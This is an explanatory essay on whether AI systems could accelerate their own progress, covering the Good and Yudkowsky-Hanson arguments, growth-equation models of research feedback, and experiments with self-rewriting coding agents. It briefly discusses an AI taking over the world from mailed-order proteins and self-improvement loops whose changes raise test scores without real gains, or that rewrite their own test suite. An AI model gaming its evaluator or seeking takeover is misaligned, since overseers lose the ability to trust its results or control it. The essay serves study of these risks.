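# Recursive self-improvement and planning by simulation: could an AI accelerate its own progress and search its way to the best plan?

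## What are the two arguments, and what does each assume?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable version of itself or a more capable successor. In planning by simulation, or plan search, a computer generates many candidate plans, predicts the result of each, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Discussions of catastrophic risk from AI often combine the two. They argue that an AI that improves AI would speed up its own progress, and that the resulting system could try out many plans in simulation before carrying out the best one. The idea of self-improvement dates from the 1960s, but most of the engineering is very recent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take some part in their own improvement, and 74% of those papers appeared in 2026, though the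 search favoured recent work.

One example can illustrate both arguments. Suppose an AI company has a training program, the code that turns data and computing power into a finished model. The company's current model has written 1,000 possible changes to that program. Most would do little, some would make the next model better, and a few would ruin it. A full training run is slow and expensive, so the company can try only one change at full scale and must choose which.

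To choose, the company needs a simulator, a program or learned model that predicts the results of an action. Here it could be a miniature training run, with a small model standing in for the large one. One simulated run from start to finish is called a rollout. The company also needs an evaluator, which assigns a score to each candidate. In this case, the evaluator is a suite of test problems for the trained model to solve, but proof checkers, learned reward models and human raters are evaluators too. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" is undefined without one.

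### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's version

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, "unquestionably" leading to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

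Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. By his definition, the machine designs better than people do, so if people could build it, it could plausibly build a better one. An explosion needs that step to repeat. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the implicit chain, in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, each more able at AI research than the last. Good's definition leaves open how large the later steps are. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

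One can reject that thesis. Suppose the best of the 1,000 changes makes the next model 5% better, and that model then writes 1,000 more. If every later round also yields 5%, the gains compound without end. If the later rounds yield 2%, then 0.8%, and keep shrinking at that rate, the total gain never reaches 9%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something AI can't supply. Which happens depends on the growth equations.

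Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", thought that progress should either "flatline or FOOM" (his word for a very rapid takeoff) once an AI could rewrite its own cognitive algorithms. He made this argument in a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In all of history so far, he wrote, whatever did the improving had stayed roughly constant. Evolution improved brains without becoming much better at improving them, and brains produced science, which has not redesigned the brain. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be improving the thing that does the improving, which he compared to reinvesting the interest on a bond. He thought progress would then settle at a pace between the two extremes only if diminishing returns followed exactly the right law.

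In Yudkowsky's own examples of machine self-improvement, the improvement always stopped. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code, but this speeds it up only once, by perhaps 50%. Eurisko, an early AI program, modified some of its own rules of thumb, used the improved rules to make a few more modifications, and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky attributed this to how weak these programs were compared with the people who wrote them.

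The economist Robin Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to build better ones, in private, until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

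Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project wasn't recursive enough because better software did not give the team better brains. Hanson thought the main question was which comparison to use, since an AI that changes its own architecture can look unprecedented or familiar depending on how it is described. Hanson's argument still partly applies to the company with its 1,000 changes, because the company depends on chips, data and many discoveries made elsewhere. But the comparison with Engelbart is weaker when a model writes all 1,000 changes, because the model has taken over part of the inventing, which Engelbart's tools left to people.

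### Three meanings of one term

In a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham trace much confusion to the term "recursive self-improvement". Everyone agrees that it involves a model's capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

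The example company already qualifies under the loosest meaning, even if its engineers throw out 990 of the changes and pick among the rest by hand, but it falls far short of Favaro and Clark's meaning. Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. A company with people at every step might still accelerate if each new model made those people faster by a growing margin, while a company with no people in the loop might gradually stop improving if each batch of changes yielded less than the one before. Clark has separated the two ideas elsewhere, and Cunningham quotes him on a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

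Whitfill and Cunningham decided not to use the term in a technical sense, and they ask how strong the feedback is instead. Their joint paper with seven other economists (the one by Cunningham and colleagues) supplies stricter vocabulary:

- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
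- R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ the researchers.
- An intelligence explosion means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is far more than Good asked for, since he needed only machines that leave people far behind.

Forethought keeps the old term "recursive self-improvement" and uses it very broadly, including for cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. This seems better because the term then doesn't imply any particular speed of improvement.

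Chen and colleagues make a different distinction, which bears more directly on how far anyone can trust the result. They call it bounded self-refinement when a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement when the system also modifies the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. The company's process is bounded as long as it scores every change with the same test suite, but it becomes open-ended if the model can rewrite the test suite as well. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

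### What the system improves

The "self" in self-improvement is also ambiguous. An AI can improve at least four things, and success with one is only weak evidence that it will succeed with the others.

The scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent, is the easiest part to change. An agent can inspect and edit its own scaffold without changing the model. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, are the next easiest. A model can generate its own training data or rewards and learn from them, though Chen and colleagues note that the quality of those data or rewards limits the gain.

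The 1,000 changes concern the training algorithm, so any benefit goes to a successor rather than to the model that proposed them. The last candidate is the research organisation with its chips, including the way it chooses experiments and the hardware it can afford. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes AI that makes only training or inference more efficient from AI that improves the research process. Cunningham and colleagues describe another route, in which more capable models bring in revenue that buys chips, which help to produce more capable models. Good also allowed for a machine that improves itself "by acquiring new equipment".

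With those distinctions in place, the self-improvement argument rests on these premises:

1. AI can do the work of improving AI, or enough of it to matter.
2. The improvements raise the ability that produces improvements. A change that gives the next model better prose and no better research skill does not close the loop.
3. The gain from each round does not shrink too quickly.
4. Chips, data and the time that experiments take do not hold the loop back.
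5. Something can tell a real improvement from a change that merely scores well.

People tend to argue about the third and fourth assumptions and pay less attention to the fifth, but the plan-search argument depends on it just as heavily.

### The plan-search argument

One version of the argument for planning by simulation comes from Isaac King, a reader whom the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. King points to computers' success at chess and argues that the real world also follows "relatively simple deterministic rules", namely physics, and differs only in having many more possible moves. He concludes that one could simulate the physical world and train a neural network on the data. Lee objects that a useful simulator would need a lot of real-world data.

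King describes practice, which isn't quite the same as planning. His network learns in simulation beforehand, and his proposal doesn't require it to compare plans when it makes a decision. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, practices by playing against itself and plans by examining many sequences of moves before it chooses one.

Lee cites Nick Bostrom only for the prediction that AI will surpass humans at other cognitive tasks, as it has at chess. The passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in Cunningham's survey is about an AI designing improved versions of itself and doesn't mention simulated plans.

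Yudkowsky comes closer to the simulation argument in one exchange with Hanson, where he suggests that a sufficiently smart AI could take over the world starting from a few proteins ordered by mail. Hanson replied that this assumes extreme intelligence, since a week-old machine with no visible effect on the world beyond the order would know enough to build an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Yudkowsky doesn't invoke simulation there, but such a plan would have to work with almost no practice. It would therefore need very accurate predictions, and simulation is the obvious candidate for producing them.

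None of these passages contains the whole argument. A full version needs five premises, and the choice among the 1,000 changes shows what each one demands:

1. The AI can generate good candidates. If all 1,000 changes are poor, a perfect ranking will find only the least poor.
2. It can predict their results. Scores from the miniature runs have to track the scores that full-size runs would get.
3. The ranking is right at the top, where the choice falls. A simulator might separate 990 duds from ten good changes and still put the wrong one first, and a lucky overestimate is especially likely to end up there.
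4. The search is cheap and fast enough. If a miniature run costs 1% of a full one, testing all 1,000 changes costs as much as ten full runs.
5. The AI can carry out the plan as simulated. The full-size run has to use the same code under conditions that match the miniature in every way that matters. A plan that involves other people also needs them to behave as their simulated versions did.

Good had already noted that anyone following the "principle of rationality", the advice to maximize expected utility, must also allow for the expected cost of handling information, including theorizing. A planner that could in principle compare every option may therefore have to settle for comparing a few.

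"Running many simulations" can also mean two things. The company might simulate one change many times, because training involves chance, for example in the order in which a model sees its data. If the chance effects are independent from run to run, averaging fifty simulations of change 17 cuts the random error to about a seventh of what a single run would have. This gives a good estimate of how change 17 does in the simulator but doesn't show whether change 18 is better. Or the company might simulate each of the 1,000 changes once, which produces a ranking but leaves the full random error in every score. Simulating every change fifty times would reduce that error but take 50,000 runs. Repetition also reduces only random error: if the simulator systematically overrates change 17, more runs won't correct that.

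### How the arguments join

Suppose the model picks a good change and the company trains a successor with it. The successor writes better candidates and predicts their results more accurately, so it makes a better choice from the next 1,000. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the same loop, in which a machine that improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving". The model uses plan search to find improvements to itself, and each improvement should give the next search better candidates and a better simulator.

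The combined argument needs a further assumption, that self-improvement makes the AI better at planning in the world at large. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. A system could become very good at choosing changes to a training program while remaining mediocre at predicting what a rival company or a government will do next.

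Mistakes are also unusually easy to reverse when the plans being searched are changes to a training program. The company can run the winning change, measure the new model and go back to the old code if the result disappoints, so a mistake in the ranking wastes only one training run. The company can't check a plan this way if it has to work the first time, among people who react to it. Even for training programs, the check is only as good as the test suite. If the suite measures the wrong thing, the company will keep a worse model without noticing and use it to write the next 1,000 changes.

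## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

When an AI company uses each model to build the next, better models do more of the research, but the easy improvements run out. Researchers usually describe these opposing effects with a differential equation, which links how fast a quantity grows to how large it already is. Forethought considers this a logical choice because physicists, engineers and economists model other feedback loops the same way.

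### The Jones equation

Much of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, so A measured this way doubled about every nine months. L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which that labour increases A.

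The exponent λ describes crowding among researchers working at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. At λ = 0.5, doubling it increases progress by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes the effect of earlier success. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

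(dA/dt) / A = L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the denominator grows with A, and the same team manages a smaller percentage each year. For example, if β = 1, a team that raises A from 1 to 2 in its first year will reach 3 in its second, a gain of 50%, and 4 in its third, a gain of 33%. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, because each 10% gain takes more work than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required a growing research effort, so β is above zero there.

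The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, determines how much the effort must grow. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so labour growth of 1% a year sustains efficiency growth of λ/β per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the return in terms of doublings. If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, the return is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, the return is 2.

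### Letting AI do the research

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as the company can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose also that doubling A doubles the labour those chips supply, because they can run twice as many copies of the model, or the same number of copies that each get twice as much done. L is then proportional to A, and substituting it into the equation gives

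dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β:

- If λ < β, the growth rate falls as A rises. Efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly in percentage terms.
- If λ = β, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- If λ > β, the growth rate rises with A. This is self-sustaining acceleration, and with constant exponents A goes to infinity in finite time.

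Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table applies this to a process whose first doubling takes 12 months, with λ = 1 throughout.

| Who does the research | β | Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.8 | 1.74 times as long as the last | 12, 20.9, 36.4 | 344 years |
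| AI | 1.25 | 1.19 times as long | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 25 years |
| AI | 1 | just as long | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.87 times as long | 12, 10.4, 9.1 | under 6 years |

In the bottom row, the doubling times form a geometric series, 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + ..., which adds up to 12/(1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. In the model, A passes every finite number before then. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes longer than the last, but AI labour still helps a great deal. The second doubling takes 14.3 months, while a fixed team of people facing the same β would need 28.5.

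The outcome is very sensitive to β. At β = 0.98 the loop still accelerates, but the series sums to about 73 years, and for most of that time the process would look like ordinary exponential growth.

No real process follows the bottom row forever. After 40 doublings, efficiency would have risen about a trillionfold, and the next doubling would take about a day and a half. But training each new model takes time, even if an AI does it. The exponents won't stay constant either, because they describe past progress over a limited range and some techniques have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs on a chip, which can improve only by a factor of two if it already runs at 50% efficiency. The process therefore can't reach the infinity in the equation, and we can't tell from the equation alone how far the acceleration would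 get before something else stops it.

### What full automation does by itself

AI does all the research in both the accelerating and fading cases, so full automation doesn't explain the difference between them. In this model, Good's argument holds only if λ is also larger than β.

Automation raises L, possibly by a lot and all at once. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the results. They argue, in Forethought's summary of the report, that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today whatever the value of β, though it might not keep accelerating.

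Progress can be fast even if the loop fades, because the growth rate jumps when automation arrives. Suppose that automation immediately multiplies research labour by 100, that efficiency had been tripling every year, and that λ = 1 and β = 1.25, as in the fading case. The growth rate jumps to 100 times its old value and then starts to fall. It doesn't return to the old value until efficiency has risen by a factor of 100 million, which takes about three and a half years. Physical limits would surely intervene first, and λ = 1 is generous, since a hundred times as many researchers would get in each other's way.

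To judge whether the loop would fade, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human AI researchers has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster, which implies that the return to research is above 1 and the loop would speed up. They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more capable ones within months, even without more computing power.

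They also note that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation could take months. But they argue that past algorithmic improvements have let experiments and training runs use less compute, so the loop could keep shortening its own delays.

Their comparison probably overstates the return to research effort. It measures effort by counting people, but those people also had more and more chips for their experiments, and some of the progress probably came from the additional chips. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that help. Ho and Whitfill say more generally that empirical work on this question has used flawed data and models, and they attribute the experts' disagreement to the lack of strong evidence. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that the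 software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about even.

### Following the loop through capability

So far we have assumed that L rises in exact proportion to A, which is convenient but has little support. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a series of relationships that researchers could in principle measure. In their account, algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine a model's capability, C. Capability and human labour then produce further improvements in efficiency, which raise capability again.

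The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The elasticities along a loop multiply. Suppose 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% more improvements per year. Then 1% more efficiency gives 0.6% more improvements per year by this route. If either elasticity falls to zero, more efficiency has no effect on improvements per year by this route.

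Efficiency also affects further improvements directly, because each improvement can make the next one harder or easier to find. This direct effect is the exponent 1 − β from the Jones equation. The loop accelerates if the direct effect and the effect through capability add up to more than 1. With β = 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5, and adding the example's 0.6 through capability gives 1.1. So 1% more efficiency brings 1.1% more improvement per year, and the growth rate rises.

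To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, chips for experiments and AI labour into a single quantity called research effort. The condition for acceleration then becomes a product of three factors:

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because output and effort have grown at about the same rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and the staff of the leading companies and the supply of AI chips have grown about as fast.

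Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute is associated with about 4.5 more ECI points. They define C as the exponential of the index, so this slope becomes an elasticity of C with respect to compute of 6.5. They also assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

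Now the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A company needs roughly 15% more efficiency to gain one ECI point, and with a return of 1, it needs roughly 15% more research effort to get that efficiency. If the more capable model adds at least that much effort, the next point comes sooner than the last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so by this test, progress would have sped up only if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

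No one has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, estimates of AI's benefit to engineering weren't clearly above zero. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 per point, or about 9%. The product of the three factors is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or roughly 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the engineers would have had to report a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

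### How much weight the calibration can bear

All of these numbers are uncertain, some by enough to reverse the result. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold a year, for the basic training of small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole development process. If we use the tenfold estimate and change nothing else, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. With the 1.5-fold estimate, the threshold is over 40%.

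The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because the companies don't publish how they divide their spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say research effort may be growing much faster than they assume, which would lower the return. They keep the older figure partly because they don't know what share of spending goes to AI labour, and partly because the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024.

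They consider 6.5 the best-measured of the three numbers, but it depends on efficiency and training compute being interchangeable. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so the measured effect of more compute may be a poor guide to the effect of better algorithms.

The 9% is even weaker evidence. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. It also concerns engineers, and engineering is only part of research. Finally, the survey appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model.

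Even an accurate average could hide the value of the latest point, which matters most. Suppose the first seven of those 16 points had made no difference to productivity and the last nine had produced the entire fourfold gain. The gain per point over those nine would be ln 4 / 9, or 0.154, which equals the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, but they don't rule out that it could become so soon. The evidence that it isn't yet strong enough is thin, and both judgments depend on a quantity that companies could measure much better than outsiders can.

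Their paper also allows a different estimate, which bears on full automation. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the middle factor equals the share of the budget that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. Older data suggest that gaining one point is worth about the same as running roughly 15 to 30% more copies. At the upper end of that range, the loop would accelerate once AI labour took up just over half of the research budget. At the lower end, it would fall slightly short even if AI labour took up the whole budget, and companies are likely to keep spending some of it on experiments. The range rests on two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so it is no more reliable than the 9% figure. Still, it shows that a fully automated laboratory could also miss the threshold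 because its better models don't improve enough at research.

### Adding money and chips

All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets it grow. In its model, AI raises economic output, some of that output pays for more research and computing power, and progress in one field of research helps the others.

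Loops that are too weak to accelerate separately can accelerate together if each speeds up the other. Suppose that 1% better software raises the rate of further software improvement by 0.6%, and that the same is true of hardware. Either field would slow down if the other stood still. Now suppose that 1% progress in each field also raises the rate of improvement in the other by 0.5%. If both get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so both accelerate. For a larger network, one puts all the elasticities (here 0.6 and 0.5) in a matrix and checks whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

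In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They call this an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration in a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They also report there that if AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Tasks in hardware research matter most, and automating one does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production.

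The 13% is low largely because of how the model combines tasks. It assumes that each doubling of AI labour raises output by the same proportion, however abundant that labour already is. Suppose AI has taken over 13% of the tasks in a workplace where people used to do all the work. Under this assumption, multiplying the AI labour by 100 raises output by about 80%, and multiplying it by a million raises output sixfold. If the work instead needs every task in fixed proportions, output can't rise by more than about 15%, because people still have to do the other 87%. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they reply that growth could still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They also say that an economy only just above the threshold might need many decades to reach the singularity.

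Their six years and the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues are compatible because the two papers, which share an author in Basil Halperin, describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the software loop's recent strength, while many people still work in it. They leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because those loops will be slower. The six-year simulation starts from a world in which AI already does all software research. In the version of the first model that includes economic growth, the economic loops add to the software loop, so they would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. There is little direct evidence on whether they do.

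Forethought's estimates follow the same pattern. It gives about a 65% chance that better chip technology alone would be enough to sustain acceleration, and about an 80% chance that building more chips alone would be. Both are higher than its estimate for software, although factories take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. If the answer is above one, the outbreak grows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

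R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity if none of the benefit is lost along the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. The denominator σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if R is below 1, the effects of the improvement die away.

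In the simple model with AI labour, R is λ/β, which is 1.25 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the fading case. Cunningham and colleagues estimate three factors whose product plays the same role as R, and Burtsev notes that they arrived at a closely related condition independently.

The general speed of research doesn't appear in the formula. If a company doubles its research speed in the fading case, successive doublings take 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months instead of 12, 14.3 and 17, so progress is twice as fast but still slows down. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. How steeply benchmark scores rise is therefore poor evidence of whether AI improvements are driving further improvements.

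Burtsev also includes the delay before a better model starts to help with research. The effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however fast the research in between. With R = 1.25 and a delay of six months, that effect takes at least 19 months to double. A fixed delay also keeps ability from becoming infinite in the accelerating case, because today's research relies on a model finished six months ago, whose ability is finite. If Eth and Davidson are right that better algorithms would shorten the delay, it will limit growth less as progress continues.

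A loop with R well above 1 may not stay there. Burtsev models a research paradigm as having a limit on the capability its methods can reach. As capability approaches this limit, σ grows without bound and R falls towards zero, so the acceleration ends. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and restart the acceleration.

To compare possible paths, he places artificial general intelligence halfway to the limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. He sets the speed so that without feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach the first and 96 to reach the second. With weak feedback that never brings R above 1, it takes 21 and 74 years, so even a loop that never accelerates can bring superintelligence forward by 22 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes 4.5 and just under 5 years. No one has measured these feedback strengths. He chose them to show different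 kinds of behaviour, and the dates aren't forecasts.

The same framework applies to several laboratories at once. If they learn enough from one another, R can exceed 1 for the group while staying below 1 for each one. In Burtsev's example of an open research community, no laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, yet the group gets from general intelligence to superintelligence in under three years. His closed laboratories, which share little, take about six. The numbers are again illustrative, but the example shows how a whole industry could accelerate without any one company pulling away from the rest. This partly revives Hanson's objection to the lone company that improves its own tools.

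The evaluator affects R through the factor χ. Suppose the company with 1,000 candidate changes accepts those that score highest on its test suite, and some of them raise the score without making the next model any better at research. Those changes add nothing to the loop, so χ falls. If R would be 1.25 when every accepted change delivers the gain its score suggests, it drops below 1 once more than a fifth of that expected gain fails to appear.

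## What have systems that rewrite their own code achieved?

Several research groups have built small self-improvement loops, and most follow the same procedure. The system starts with a working program, proposes a change, tests the changed version, and keeps the change if the score is good enough. Then it repeats the process. Some systems keep only the best version so far, while others archive many versions so that a later round can go back to one that looked unpromising at first.

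Karpathy's autoresearch is one of the simplest examples. An AI agent edits a training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model does better on one validation measure. Otherwise it restores the old script. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog overview of the field, about 20 of roughly 700 edits (3%) survived. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, and they also worked on a model twice as deep.

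### From proof to testing

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter procedure in 2003. His Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code and, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. It would never accept a change because of a lucky test result, but the guarantee would still depend on the utility function and the assumptions about the world that its designers supplied.

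*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that for most changes to an agent's code, proving that the change will help is impossible in practice. Its example is a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool looks useful, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on how the language model inside the agent was trained, and no one knows how to derive that from axioms. It is much easier to give the agent the tool and count how many problems it solves. But a benchmark covers only a sample of cases, so a change can pass the test and still do harm in others.

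### Rewriting the scaffold

Much of this work changes the scaffold and leaves the language model alone. An early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, rewrites a program known as an improver. The improver takes another program and a measure of how well that program works, and uses a language model to write a better version. Since the improver is a program too, it can take itself as the input. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) defines one round as

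I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_{t−1} is the current improver and L is the language model, which stays fixed. The evaluator, û, measures how much an improver raises the scores of programs for other tasks. The loop found non-trivial improvements, though less often when the language model got an English description of û instead of its source code.

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites a whole coding agent. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten coding tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The strongest agents go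 on to a set of 200 tasks. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. This was useful because the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

The language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks in existing software projects, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent began replacing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

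In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. The starting agent's scores were nearly the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't noticeably easier for it. Some of the apparent gain probably came from choosing the agent that happened to do best on those 50.

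Still, most of the improvement was real, and much of it transferred:

| Benchmark that guided the search | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
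| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The most striking result in the table is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than the older model in the original scaffold but gained 40 points in the evolved one. A good scaffold can therefore remain useful with a newer model than the one it was developed with. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, so transfer between benchmarks isn't guaranteed.

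Other work on scaffolds in 2026 also found gains that carried over to new models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes LIFE-HARNESS, which evolved the code around a model with only 4 billion parameters and then used the same code to improve seventeen other models. The company Poetiq reported that a scaffold built by its system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a competitive programming benchmark from 78.6% to 90.9% and improved every other model the company tried.

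### Does the improver get better at improving?

A better coding agent should also be better at rewriting its own code, since that is a coding task too. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of their system in which the starting agent made every modification, even to agents that had become better than it. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is the best evidence that any of these systems got better at improving itself.

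The comparison shows only that feedback kept progress going for longer. That also happens in the fading case of the Jones equation, so it isn't evidence of acceleration. The full run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. A percentage score is also poorly suited to detecting acceleration, because it has to flatten out before it reaches 100%.

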